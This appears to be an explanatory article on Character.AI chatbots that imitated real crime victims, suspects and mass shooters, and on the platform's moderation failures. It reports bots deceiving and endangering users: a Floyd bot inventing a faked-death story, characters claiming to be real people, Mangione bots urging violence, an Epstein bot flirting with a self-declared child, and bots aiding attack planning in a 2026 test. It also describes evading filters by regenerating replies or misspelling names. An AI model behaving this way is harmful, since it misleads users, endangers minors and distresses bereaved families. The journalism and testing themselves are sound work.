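# Character.AI bots of real crime victims, suspects and people in the news

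## How a user could turn a real person into a public chatbot

Character.AI is a companion-bot platform, a website and app where people hold continuing, often emotional or role-play conversations with chatbot personas. Users make most of these personas, called characters, and each has a name, a picture, a description and an opening message. Many characters come from anime, video games and television, but others use the names and faces of real people. In 2024 and 2025, reporters and bereaved families found characters imitating murder victims, dead teenagers, accused killers and mass shooters. The makers did not have consent from the people they imitated or their relatives, and the company's terms banned impersonation.

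Two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies, the company behind the site, in November 2021. At Google they had developed LaMDA, a large language model (a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next), which Google had declined to release to the public. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025), which ruled on a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of talking to characters. At that stage of a case, the judge takes the plaintiff's version of the facts as true. A public test version of Character.AI opened in September 2022. In August 2024 Google agreed a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

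Character.AI had over 20 million monthly users in October 2024, according to Lee and Joseph (2026) in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*. One estimate gave 18 million characters in 2023, according to Gazetteer SF's October 2024 news report *Chatbot service Character.ai takes down school shooting, ‘Diddy party’ simulators*. But the company later said that users were creating hundreds of thousands of new characters every day, as Nolan (2025) reported in *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide*. Even 200,000 a day would add 73 million in a year, so the 18 million figure is either long out of date or a count of something narrower, such as public characters only. In the three million character pages that Lee and Joseph collected, the median character had only 373 interactions, and 1.6% of the characters accounted for over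 80% of all use.

### Filling in the form

A user could make the simplest kind of character in less than a minute. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study of 5.8 million characters, found that the creation page required only a name and a greeting.

The maker could give a character anyone's name. A recognisable name, such as "Albert Einstein", could shape the replies even if the maker added almost nothing else, because a language model's training text is likely to contain a good deal about Einstein. The maker could also upload a picture to go next to the name and add a tagline, a short line that appeared with the name in listings and helped other users find the character.

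The maker could use up to 500 characters in the description to cover traits, history and mannerisms. The definition was a free-form box that held up to 32,000 characters. Makers mostly filled it with example dialogue, typed like a play script with a name, a colon and a line of speech, to give the model a pattern to continue. The greeting opened every conversation and was the only part of the chat that the maker wrote word for word. The site showed the maker's username beside it.

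The user could then add a voice, which was also optional. Gazetteer SF reported that a high-quality clip of 15 seconds was enough to create one. Digital Trends' *How to use voice in Character.AI* gives the range as 10 to 15 seconds and explains how to upload the clip, preview the result, name the voice and choose whether to make it public. Other users could attach a public voice to their own characters, so the person who supplied a recording and the person who built the bot might never have been in contact. The company added spoken calls in June 2024, and GamesBeat's *Character.ai lets users voice chat with real or fictional AI-powered Characters* presented emulating real people as one of the uses.

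The maker's last choice was the character's visibility. Private characters were open only to their maker, and unlisted ones were open to people with the link. Characters were public by default, so a maker who ignored the setting published the character to everyone.

Anybody could then search for the bot by name. Internet Matters, a British online-safety charity, noted that the search box did not appear to filter search terms. Each public character had an overview page showing the maker's username, the description and the number of interactions. The maker could see this number but could not read other users' conversations. The page also offered "chat starters", suggested opening lines that a user could send with a click. The platform's own AI generated these lines, including those for bots of real people.

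The published walk-throughs describe no request for proof that the maker was the person named, or that the person or a relative had agreed. Kieserman and colleagues did find a basic keyword filter on the text, but it worked inconsistently and was meant to stop slurs and profanity, not real people's names. Publishing a voice brought up one extra confirmation notice, but Digital Trends doesn't mention the user having to supply any evidence. The terms of service forbade uploading recordings of other people without their consent, as Gazetteer SF pointed out, but relied on users to comply. Character.AI also did not check the date of birth that users gave to establish their age, according to Hwb, the Welsh Government's education site.

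### One model, many personas

On Character.AI, someone who "created an AI" of a dead person normally used persona prompting, a much simpler method than training a model on that person's letters, posts and recordings.

When a visitor sends a message, the platform gives its language model a block of text containing what the maker typed into the form, the greeting, the conversation so far and the new message. The model generates a likely continuation, a few letters at a time, and the site displays it as the character's reply. Other characters use the same underlying model with different text. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of writing, and writing a persona doesn't change them. The distinction isn't strict, since Lee and Joseph describe the process as "prompting and/or lightweight fine-tuning" and users' star ratings could also change a character slightly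 over time, but neither amounts to training the model on a biography.

A bot can state a true fact about a person if its maker typed that fact in or if the fact was common enough in the model's training text. The training text contains a lot about celebrities but almost nothing about a private person, and makers often typed in little as well. Lee and Joseph found that only 33% of the bots they collected had a long description and 4% had a definition.

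Suppose a user makes a character of a retired nurse, with only her name and a one-line greeting, and a visitor asks where she trained. The AI continues the conversation as the nurse, and a nurse would know where she trained, so it will most likely name a hospital. The answer will read naturally but probably be false. Saying she didn't know would be more accurate, but it would be odd for a nurse to say, and the service was built to keep the character going. Hwb tells parents and teachers that the AI stays in character, "making the conversation feel genuine".

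Both the maker and the company influence what a bot says. The Florida court, still taking Garcia's allegations as true, wrote that custom characters rely primarily on the platform's programming and training data, although the user's inputs influence them. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argued in a complaint about therapist-style bots that makers have "very limited ability to determine LLM outputs". Garcia and the Federation both wanted to hold the company responsible, so they had a reason to emphasize its role. Their view fits how bots answer questions the maker never foresaw. It fits less well when the maker has filled most of the definition box with sample speeches, and the maker still chooses whom to imitate. Kieserman and colleagues note that the maker-written text in their data shows how makers want their bots to behave, and that the bots may behave otherwise.

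### The two George Floyd bots

Derek Chauvin, a Minnesota police officer, murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020 by kneeling on his neck. A video of the killing set off Black Lives Matter protests around the world. Four years later, Character.AI had at least two public characters of Floyd. The fullest account of them is The Daily Dot's *George Floyd chatbots pop up on AI site already facing criticism* (24 October 2024).

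The first bot's counter showed over 13,300 chats and the second's showed 1,047. Lee and Joseph found a median of 373 per character in a crawl that covers the same month, so the first bot had about 36 times the median and the second nearly three times. The counter does not show how many people used each bot. Kieserman and colleagues understand it as the total number of message exchanges across all users. If they are right, a few dozen persistent users could account for much of either number.

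The makers must have supplied some of what the Daily Dot saw. They chose Floyd and entered his name. The form has a box for a tagline, and the first bot's was "I can't breath", a misspelling of the words Floyd spoke under Chauvin's knee. Both bots had a voice that seemed intended to mimic Floyd's. Makers can also attach a voice on the form, although either maker could have picked one that somebody else had uploaded. The Daily Dot could learn little about the makers. One account had made only the Floyd character, and the other had also made a villager from the game Minecraft.

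When the reporter asked the first bot where it was, it replied that Floyd was living in Detroit. When pressed, it answered that he was in the witness protection programme after "powerful people" faked his death. The second bot, asked a similar question, replied that he was in Heaven and at peace.

The model probably invented both bots' stories. Nobody outside the company has published what the two makers typed into their description and definition boxes, so a maker could have planted the faked-death story there. Still, the order of the first bot's answers looks like improvisation. The reporter's question assumed that the speaker was somewhere, and a city is an ordinary answer. After the bot said Detroit, further questions called for an explanation of how a man whose death was world news could be living there. A faked death with witness protection is a stock explanation in thrillers and conspiracy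 theories. The second bot's answer, Heaven, provides a location for a persona that accepts Floyd is dead. The two stories cannot both be true, and neither bot needed any record of Floyd's life to generate its own. Asking the same question in several fresh conversations would have helped show whether the faked-death story was planted, because a story in the definition should keep coming back, while an improvised one should change. The Daily Dot does not describe such a test.

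The second bot also generated a statement that its purpose was to emulate Floyd's personality using facts about his "life, values and beliefs" and information from its creator. The same model produced this statement in the same way as the line about Heaven, so it is no better as evidence of what the creator had entered, even though it reads like documentation.

For some questions, the Daily Dot got only a notice that the reply would have broken the service's guidelines. The company flagged both characters for removal after they became known.

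### Deception, portrayal and permission

Reports about such bots tend to call everything wrong with them "impersonation". The word covers at least three things, and a bot can do one without the others.

Whether a bot deceives a user depends on who the user believes is speaking. Character.AI's character pages could openly describe a persona as an AI, but Garcia's complaint, as the Florida court summarised it, describes typing dots like those in a messaging app, hesitations such as "Uhm", and many characters that insisted they were real people when users asked. Probably few visitors to the Floyd bots believed that Floyd himself was answering, especially from Heaven. They might still have come away with a false idea of what happened to him, because the witness-protection story is false whoever they thought was telling it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists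 the case as *Incident 850*, and the entry's title uses the word "misrepresent", which is more exact than "deceive".

Much of Character.AI was portrayal, as when an actor plays a politician in a film and everyone knows it is a performance. Lee and Joseph counted 2.2 billion interactions with characters based on real people, chiefly K-pop singers, followed by internet and other celebrities and athletes. They note that fan fiction about real people is nothing new. However, their count mainly captures famous people because it includes only names that appeared in more than 25 greetings, so a murdered teenager with a single bot would have been left out.

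A chatbot can use someone's name, face or voice without permission even if it fools nobody. A clear example is the chatbot of Jennifer Crecente, whose ex-boyfriend killed her in 2006, when she was in her last year of high school. According to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024), the Character.AI page had her full name, her yearbook photograph and a false biography that made her a video game journalist. The page also called her an "AI character", so visitors who read it knew it was a chatbot. Her father, who found the page through a Google alert, was not deceived, but he objected to the page existing at all. He wrote to the company demanding, among other things, that it block any further attempt to recreate her. The Daily Dot reported on the letter but could not establish how Character.AI would stop users from making characters of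 other people without their consent.

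## Whom the bots imitated and what reporters found

The known bots imitated either victims, most of them children or teenagers, or people accused or convicted of serious crimes. Relatives and their lawyers came across a few of the bots of victims. Journalists and researchers found most of the others by searching the site for well-known names and talking to the characters that came up.

### Murder victims and dead teenagers

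Drew Crecente runs a charity against teen dating violence in his daughter Jennifer's name and keeps a Google alert for mentions of her. At 4:30 a.m. on 2 October 2024, the alert sent him a link to the page of a Character.AI bot of her, according to Loh's Business Insider report *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot*. Google had indexed the page that morning, but Crecente did not know who had made it or when.

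The Daily Dot (2024) reported that the picture on the page matched those in news coverage of Jennifer's death. But the technology site Futurism pointed out that nothing on the page suggested she was a real person, let alone a murder victim. Her false career as a video game journalist probably came from her uncle, Brian Crecente, who founded the gaming news site Kotaku. A language model could easily have mixed the two up when generating a few lines about Jennifer Crecente, although the bot's maker may have typed the text by hand. The page's counter showed 69 chats, less than a fifth of the site's median, and most of the users probably did not know who she was.

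Crecente never talked to the bot, according to The Washington Post. He told Business Insider that he felt fury, confusion and disgust, and sorrow at having to face the killing again after 18 years. Sue Morris, who directs bereavement services at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, told Loh that unexpectedly seeing a dead relative's likeness is still very painful many years later. In his letter to the company, Crecente called the distress intentional. The page gives little support for that, since someone who wanted to hurt the family would be unlikely to present Jennifer as a games journalist.

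Later that month The Telegraph found bots of two British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Molly died by suicide in November 2017, aged 14, after viewing posts about suicide and depression online. Two teenagers murdered Brianna, who was 16, in 2023. The Molly bot had her photograph and a slightly misspelt version of her name, and introduced itself as an "expert on the final years of Molly's life", according to the Sky News report *'A gut punch'* (Carroll, 2024). The Telegraph also found a bot of Brianna's mother, Esther Ghey, who is alive and could have been asked for permission.

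Andy Burrows runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity that Molly's family and friends set up after her death. He called the creation of the bots "sickening" and predicted "further heartache to everyone who knew and loved Molly", according to the BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai*. Esther Ghey called the bots another example of how "manipulative and dangerous" the online world could be for young people, and asked those in power to protect them. Neither the BBC nor Sky reported how many chats the bots had, so the size of their audience is unknown.

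Futurism's *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (December 2024) describes bots of children and teenagers killed in school shootings at Columbine High School in Colorado, Sandy Hook Elementary in Connecticut, Robb Elementary in Uvalde, Texas, and a school in Belgrade. Many of the profiles included the children's full names, photographs and details of their lives. The youngest child was six. That child's bot showed nearly 16,000 chats, the highest known count for a bot of a victim and over 200 times as many as Jennifer Crecente's.

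Some makers presented the dead children as ghosts or angels, and some of the bots would give their age at death and the place where they died. Others were fan fiction in which the user played the child's friend, teacher, parent or love interest. Futurism also found simulations of the shootings themselves. These often had vague titles such as "Texas School" and showed the names of real victims only once a user opened the chat, so a parent who searched for a child's name could easily have missed them. Futurism did not name the children or quote their families, so it is unclear whether the parents knew about any of this. Unlike Crecente's, any distress they felt has not been recorded.

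Reporters also found bots of children from older cases. Gazetteer SF found one of JonBenét Ramsey, the six-year-old whose killing in Colorado in 1996 remains unsolved. A year after Gazetteer's discovery, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, found bots of Anne Frank and of Madeleine McCann, who disappeared in Portugal in 2007 at the age of three. McCann's case differs from the others because her family has never learned what happened to her. A bot can generate a false answer to that question as easily as the George Floyd bot generated its story about witness protection.

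In March 2025 Megan Garcia found a bot of her son, Sewell Setzer III, on Character.AI, which she was suing over his death. Nolan reported that her lawyers then found several more with a simple search in the app. In *Google-Backed Chatbot Platform Caught Hosting AI Impersonations of 14-Year-Old User*, Dupré counted at least four, each by a different maker, and could open all of them from accounts registered to minors.

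Some of the makers were plainly mocking Sewell. He had become attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and one bot sent users the line "Get out of my room, I'm talking to my AI girlfriend". That line reads like a greeting, the one message that makers write word for word, so the maker probably wrote it rather than the model. Another maker called a bot a "tribute", but its profile turned his death into a game by asking whether the user could "free him from C.AI". The platform's software added its usual chat starters, including one that suggested asking him which superpower he would choose for a day.

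Users could also call a bot and hear what Garcia's lawyers described as Sewell's cloned voice. Meetali Jain, one of those lawyers, tried a conversation and found the voice "eerily similar", she recalled in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026). When she asked how he felt about his family missing him, the bot answered that he missed them too but could "help more people in this consciousness". Jain was quoting from memory more than a year later, so the wording may not be exact. The reply is what one would expect from a model continuing a conversation as a dead boy who can still talk. It also gave the family's lawyer a reason why his death might have been for the best, which the bot's maker need not have planned.

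Garcia found the bots a few weeks after the first anniversary of her son's death and shortly before what would have been his sixteenth birthday. In a statement to Dupré, she said that seeing bots mock her child on the company's own site "traumatizes me all over again". A stranger had used the name of Crecente's daughter carelessly, but the bots Garcia found were jokes about how her son had lived his last months, hosted on the service she held responsible for those months.

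### Luigi Mangione, school gunmen and Jeffrey Epstein

On 4 December 2024 a gunman shot dead Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a hotel in Manhattan. Police arrested the suspect, Luigi Mangione, five days later. By 17 December, when Forbes published *Luigi Mangione AI Chatbots Give Voice To Accused UnitedHealthcare Shooter* (2024), users had made many bots imitating him. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, had counted more than a dozen on Character.AI, and Forbes found two still active at publication.

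Some makers used Mangione's own writings and social media posts, while others used public information about his background and beliefs. Graphika says the first group of bots was "trained" on his writings, but a maker on Character.AI would normally have pasted the text into the character's definition. The bots produced a confession and motives in some chats and encouraged more violence against healthcare executives in others.

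Mangione was then awaiting trial and had admitted nothing in court. On 14 August 2026 he pleaded guilty to two federal stalking charges and told the judge that he had shot Thompson, according to *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month* (Miller, 2026). The judge is due to sentence him on 18 December 2026. New York State is still prosecuting him for murder, and his lawyers argue that state law forbids a second prosecution for the same event. A hearing in the state case is set for 10 December.

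The guilty plea does not make the bots' confessions better evidence, because a bot set up to play an innocent suspect as the killer would have confessed just as fluently. The bots probably did little damage to Mangione's chance of a fair trial, since newspapers had published a handwritten note in which he took sole responsibility and wrote that "it had to be done". The mixture of real and invented words is more troubling. A user who recognised some of Mangione's actual phrases had good reason to think that the rest was his as well, including the encouragement to attack other people. An invented confession could do much more harm to a suspect who had written nothing and denied everything.

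In October 2024 Gazetteer SF counted 16 bots of Adam Lanza, who killed 20 children and six staff members at Sandy Hook, and 20 of Salvador Ramos, who killed 19 children and two teachers at Uvalde. Several let users role-play being inside the schools on the days of the attacks. Both gunmen died on the day of their attacks, so the bots could not affect a trial.

Futurism examined such bots more closely, using an account registered to a 14-year-old. The most popular Lanza bot it describes had over 27,000 chats. Its creator had made more than 20 other bots, almost all of young murderers, and stated on the profile that they were "for educational and historical purposes". But the chats seem unlikely to teach anyone about Sandy Hook, since Lanza was a sibling, an online friend or a boy playing *Dance Dance Revolution* at an arcade, and in one the user was his babysitter.

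Some bots presented the two Columbine killers, Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, as sources of comfort. One maker advertised a Harris bot as offering "empathetic support for mental health struggles", and another portrayed Klebold as a gentle boyfriend. The site's homepage recommended another Harris bot, with over 157,400 chats, to Futurism's 14-year-old test user. That bot's profile described Harris's part in the massacre and the guns he carried.

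*Character Flaws*, Graphika's early 2025 report on five chatbot platforms, helps explain the odd tone. Most of the mass-shooter bots seemed to exist for erotic role-play, with the killings mainly as backstory. Many of their makers came from the True Crime Community, an online fandom, older than these chatbots, devoted to serial killers and mass murderers. Hitler bots, by contrast, tended to repeat his ideology.

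Most people who want a romance with a dead gunman are not planning an attack, and defenders of the bots can say that such fan fiction already existed elsewhere, as Gizmodo's *Character.ai Lets Users Role Play With Chatbots Based on School Shooters* acknowledged. Peter Langman, a psychologist who studies school shootings, told Futurism that he did not think a bot would cause someone to kill. But for a person already heading towards violence, he said, encouragement or even indifference might feel like permission and "lower the threshold". That is plausible, and a bot that plays a killer as a loving friend is more likely to encourage someone than a film is, because it answers the user personally. Still, Langman's claim is an expert's judgement about a small number of vulnerable people, and none of these reports traces an attack to one of the bots.

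Bots of mass killers were still easy to find in March 2026, when Futurism ran another keyword search. It found bots of Lanza, Harris and Klebold, of lesser-known killers, and of Rickard Andersson, who had carried out a recent mass shooting at an adult school in Sweden. One account had 24 bots of mass killers. CNN found a Ramos bot that used one of his own mirror selfies.

In 2025, Effie Webb, a reporter at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, was monitoring the site when she found a bot called "Bestie Epstein". It imitated Jeffrey Epstein, the American financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019. The bot had logged more than 3,000 conversations, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. After Webb told it that she was a child, it kept flirting and pressed her to share her secrets because, it said, that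 was a "bestie's" job, according to the Bureau's *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children*.

In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Children and chatbots* (2025), Webb recounted that the chat soon became a role-play on Epstein's island, with her as someone being exploited. She told the bot outright that she was a child, and the flirting continued. Because Webb is an adult, her test is strong evidence of how the bot would respond to a user who claimed to be a child, but it doesn't show what happened to any actual child. Gazetteer SF had found an Epstein bot a year before she did. In March 2026, Gadget Review's *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios* listed new ones, including a scene called "Epstein Island Adventure".

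### How many bots, and how many people

Nobody has counted all the bots of real victims and offenders on Character.AI. The closest to a full count is Graphika's keyword search of Character.AI and four similar platforms, which covered characters active on 31 January 2025. It found no more than 50 hateful or violent-extremist characters on any one platform, and close to a dozen Mangione bots across all five.

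Those figures look low. Less than four months earlier, Gazetteer SF had found 36 Character.AI bots of only two gunmen. The company took down some bots after that story, which may account for part of the difference, but Graphika searched only a sample of keywords and so must have missed some. Its search terms were about extremism, so they were unlikely to turn up bots of Molly Russell or Jennifer Crecente. Still, Graphika compared its count with "tens or hundreds of thousands" of bots per platform, and Character.AI had millions, so these bots were a tiny share of the site even if the true number was many times higher than 50.

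A search also shows only the bots available that day. In October 2024, Gazetteer SF could not find a bot of Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in California in 2014. Futurism found one in December 2024.

The chat totals are even harder to interpret. The maker of the Lanza bots had a profile showing the figure 244,500. Futurism took this as the number of chats the user had personally had with bots on the site, while Gizmodo reported that the user's bots had logged more than 200,000 chats. The counters on individual bots are also unclear. If they count messages, as Kieserman and colleagues believe, 160 people sending 100 messages each would produce the total on the six-year-old's bot. Some of the users might have been mourning, curious or cruel, and a few were presumably reporters.

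How much this uncertainty matters depends on the harm. Crecente was distressed by a single page with 69 chats, and he would have been just as distressed if the counter had shown zero. One convincing false quotation from Mangione could mislead people who never used the site if a user copied it elsewhere. With the killer and Epstein bots, the main danger is to the people who talk to them. Judging that danger would require knowing how many users there were, how old they were and how often they came back, and the public counters record none of this.

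The known cases are also a skewed sample. Reporters searched for names they already knew, mostly from famous crimes. Crecente had an alert for his daughter's name and a brother with almost 31,000 followers on X. The company announced the bot's removal an hour and a half after his brother posted about it. Crecente told Loh that he was angry on behalf of families who "might not have a brother who has a background as a journalist". Those families may never have found out if somebody made a bot of their child.

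## How moderation worked, where it failed and what the company changed

Character.AI had a written ban on impersonation, lists of blocked words, some automatic detection and a filter on what its bots generated. A bot of a real person that got past all of these stayed up until somebody reported it.

### The written ban

The terms of service prohibited content that "impersonate[s] any person or entity", as Gazetteer SF quoted them. They also prohibited "excessively violent" content and, according to Futurism, content "promoting terrorism or violent extremism", so the company had several grounds for deleting a bot of a school gunman. These rules could stop only bot makers who read them and chose to obey, so the company mainly used them to justify deleting bots that had already been made.

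Read literally, the ban covered celebrities too. When the company took down the bot of Jennifer Crecente in October 2024, it told her uncle that it "has policies against impersonation". Users could still talk to bots of Nicki Minaj, Donald Trump and Timothée Chalamet, and Gazetteer SF could not work out where the company drew the line. The rule did not treat celebrities differently, though there is a case for doing so, since famous people expect parody and a murdered girl's family does not. The company had a commercial reason to leave the rule vague, because celebrity bots were heavily used.

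The later wording was longer but no clearer. By May 2026 the company's community guidelines told users not to impersonate "public figures or private individuals", or use anyone's name or likeness "without permission or outside of permissible contexts". *Impersonation Prohibition*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database that tracks companies' terms, points out that the guidelines never define those contexts. Read strictly, the rule requires both permission and a permissible context, so almost every celebrity bot breaks it. On a looser reading, permission is unnecessary in the right context, and someone who made a romance bot of a dead gunman could argue that fan fiction is such a context.

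### Blocklists and detection

A blocklist stops a character if its text matches a stored name or term. Character.AI told reporters that it used "industry-standard blocklists" and custom ones that it regularly expanded. A standard list probably contains slurs, sexual terms and the names of notorious extremists. A private victim's name would be on a custom list only if someone at the company had heard of her, usually after a scandal. Adding Jennifer Crecente's name on 2 October 2024 would not have stopped the bot of Molly Russell that The Telegraph found later that month.

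Makers could also get around a block on a name by changing the spelling. Gazetteer SF found no bot called Adolf Hitler, which suggests that the company had blocked the name, but it did find "Adolf_Hitler1488", with a neo-Nazi number code on the end. The Molly Russell bot had a slightly misspelt name. The company could have matched names more loosely, but this would also have blocked some unrelated characters. Blocking every character with "Epstein" in its name, for example, would stop "Bestie Epstein" but also a bot of Brian Epstein, who managed the Beatles. Blocking a surname as rare as Crecente would affect almost no unrelated characters.

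Reporters kept finding bots of Jeffrey Epstein on Character.AI after the company had removed some. It took down bots of him in October 2024, after Gazetteer SF asked about them. A year later the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found one called "Bestie Epstein", which the company also removed, according to Nolan. Gadget Review found more in March 2026. Either the company never blocked the surname or bot makers kept finding ways round the block.

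The company also claimed to do "proactive detection and moderation in a number of ways", but named only the blocklists in its statement to The Daily Dot. Detection could catch things that a list of names would miss, such as a news photograph of a victim. It did not catch the first George Floyd bot, despite the famous name and a tagline taken from his last words. The reported failures can't show how often detection worked, because reporters would not find a bot that the company deleted within minutes. The company had figures on how often detection worked but did not include them in its statements to reporters.

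### Filtered replies

Once a chat began, an output filter checked the bot's replies. If a reply appeared to break the rules, the user saw a notice that the AI sometimes generates replies that don't meet the guidelines. Gazetteer SF found that one click produced a new reply.

That click weakened the filter a good deal. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a second attempt at a reply comes out differently and may pass. If the filter caught 80% of a bot's replies to some question, and each attempt were independent, a user who tried five times would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one reply through.

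The filter protected users in some cases. It withheld almost everything that the "Adolf_Hitler1488" bot generated. But a filter for violence or sex would not normally block a line from a Sewell Setzer bot about missing his family. It also could not help Drew Crecente, who objected to his daughter's page and never opened a chat.

The filter withheld many of the Floyd bots' replies to the Daily Dot, but both bots stayed online. A character that has a murdered man's name and repeatedly triggers the filter is an obvious candidate for human review. If the company used the filter to choose bots for review, it did not work here, because the company flagged the two bots for removal only after the Daily Dot had found them.

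### Reports, removals and suspensions

Character.AI could act quickly once someone outside the company pointed out a bot. It removed the bot of Jennifer Crecente shortly after her uncle's post and later apologised, as Dupré noted in *Character.AI Confirms Mass Deletion of Fandom Characters, Says They’re Not Coming Back*. The bots of Sewell disappeared soon after Dupré sent the company links to them.

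Somebody had to find a bot before the company could act on it. Users who enjoyed romantic chats with a bot of a school gunman were unlikely to report it, and most victims' families had no reason to be on the site. Crecente learned of his daughter's bot only through his Google alert. No published account describes the company finding a bot of a dead child and telling the family.

The company also tended to remove only what it was shown. In December 2024, Futurism emailed it a sample of the school-shooting bots that anyone could find with a search. The company did not answer, but it deleted the bots in the email and left others like them online.

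Suspending a bot's maker could in theory do more than deleting the bot. According to Gazetteer SF, the crypto news site Decrypt reported that Character.AI had suspended the maker of the Crecente bot. Suspension matters little to someone who has made only one character, like the maker of the first Floyd bot, and can probably open another account, but it would matter more to the owner of the account with 24 bots of mass killers.

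### What scale excuses

The company gave reporters similar answers in each case. It stressed to the Daily Dot that the Floyd bots were "user-created". In a statement quoted in Forbes' *Character.AI Faces Scrutiny Over School Shooter Chatbots* (2025), it said the makers of the school-shooter bots had broken its terms. When Dupré asked about Sewell, it replied that users created "hundreds of thousands" of characters a day, that it had removed the ones she flagged and that it was constantly adding to its blocklist. It did not mention Sewell or his family. In its terms, which ConductAtlas also quotes, the company disclaimed all liability for characters made by third parties.

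Much of this defence is fair. Reviewing 200,000 new characters a day at 30 seconds each would take nearly 1,700 hours, a full shift for more than 200 moderators. Most of them would have approved Jennifer Crecente's page anyway, because nothing on it showed that she was a real person. The company could not reasonably have known about a page like that until someone reported it.

But a small fraction of the characters accounted for most of the use, so moderators could have covered most of it by checking popular characters first. The homepage had even recommended a bot of the Columbine killer Eric Harris to Futurism's 14-year-old test user, so the volume of new characters can't explain how the company missed that bot.

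The bots of Sewell are even harder to excuse. His mother sued the company in October 2024, so by March 2025 its lawyers had been dealing with his name for about five months. The bots' makers used variations on the name, which a blocklist requiring an exact match might have missed, but his mother's lawyers found several with a simple search in the app. An employee could have run the same search every week in a few minutes, and could also have searched for a few hundred other well-known victims and killers without reviewing the other characters created each day.

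Garcia asked how anyone could trust the company to make safe products for children if it could not keep bots of her dead child off its platform. That failure suggests that nobody at the company had the job of looking for such bots. It doesn't prove that the company also failed to make its chatbots safe in conversation, which is a different and much harder technical problem than searching for a name.

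### What the company changed

In December 2024 the company deleted many characters from *Harry Potter*, *Game of Thrones*, the DC comics films and *Looney Tunes*, some of which had millions of chats. Warner Bros. Discovery owned the film rights. Character.AI cited copyright law but would not tell Dupré whether Warner had asked for the deletions. It promised to add the deleted characters to its custom blocklists.

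The deletions were incomplete. "Sirius Black" mostly disappeared, while "Sirius Orion Black" and "Husband Snape" survived. TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI* found that users could still talk to "Harold Putter". Bots with altered names therefore escaped deletion whether they depicted a film studio's characters or dead teenagers. But the company had shown it could search for a group of names and remove most of the results, even when the bots were popular and their users were furious. Bots of Daenerys Targaryen, the character Sewell had been attached to, were among the hardest hit, and three months later the site was hosting bots of Sewell himself.

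Forbes reported that by January 2025 the company had also announced measures for users under 18, including a filter on which characters they could find and limits on topics such as crime and violence. These did not work well at first, since in March Dupré could open all four bots of Sewell from accounts registered to minors. Even a perfect filter would have left the bots available to adults, and Sewell's mother would have had the same reason to be upset.

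A further round of restrictions covered recognisable characters and figures in general. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* suggests that the company may have wanted to limit its legal liability if a bot of a copyrighted character or a real person was involved in an incident. These restrictions came closer to protecting the people imitated, but restricting recognisable figures favours the famous, because few moderators would recognise a girl murdered in 2006.

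On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced its biggest change, which was to end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited these chats to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit in stages. It also introduced an age-assurance system to sort users into age groups, where it had previously accepted whatever date of birth they typed in. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with characters. Nolan reported that the company attributed the decision partly to questions from regulators. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, called it a "good first step" but asked how the age checks would work and how suddenly losing the bots would affect teenagers who depended on them. She also noted that adults still had access to the features that create such dependence.

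If the age checks work, the ban deals with the danger that Effie Webb of the Bureau found in her chat with "Bestie Epstein". It does not protect the people imitated, because an adult could still make and publish a bot of Molly Russell. The company's 2026 measures were also for users. They included mental health resources, closer monitoring of conversations and a way to block other users, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. A bereaved parent without an account still depended on the blocklists and removal requests.

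### The tests of March 2026

In March 2026 CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, published a test of whether ten chatbots would help users plan violent attacks. Nine did not reliably discourage would-be attackers, and Character.AI did worst. Its bots helped with requests about target locations and weapons 83.3% of the time, according to Futurism.

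That figure measures what the bots would help with, and Futurism does not report whether the testers used bots of real killers. It is still relevant to those bots, because Peter Langman's worry about bots encouraging people already close to violence is more serious if a bot will also help them find a target and a gun.

That month, CNN and Futurism found bots on the site imitating mass killers. The makers had used the killers' real names and pictures and had not needed any tricks to get past the filters. Futurism asked the company what was preventing it from removing such bots and did not get an immediate reply.

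These findings show that the blocklists still did not cover some of the most notorious names in American crime 15 months after Futurism first wrote to the company about them. They cannot show whether there were fewer such bots than in 2024, because Gazetteer SF's October 2024 count covered only two gunmen and nobody has made a full count. Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, called the company's approach "deeply reactive". That description may be too generous for its handling of bots of mass killers, because the company responded to individual examples without addressing that type of bot as a whole.

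### Bankruptcy and the fate of the characters

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Investors had valued it at more than a billion dollars in March 2023 (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It kept the site running while it looked for a buyer and warned that it would wind the platform down if no suitable bid came.

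Character.AI had already agreed to sell some assets to Disney for $20 million, BNN Bloomberg reported in *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026). The final deal gives Disney certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

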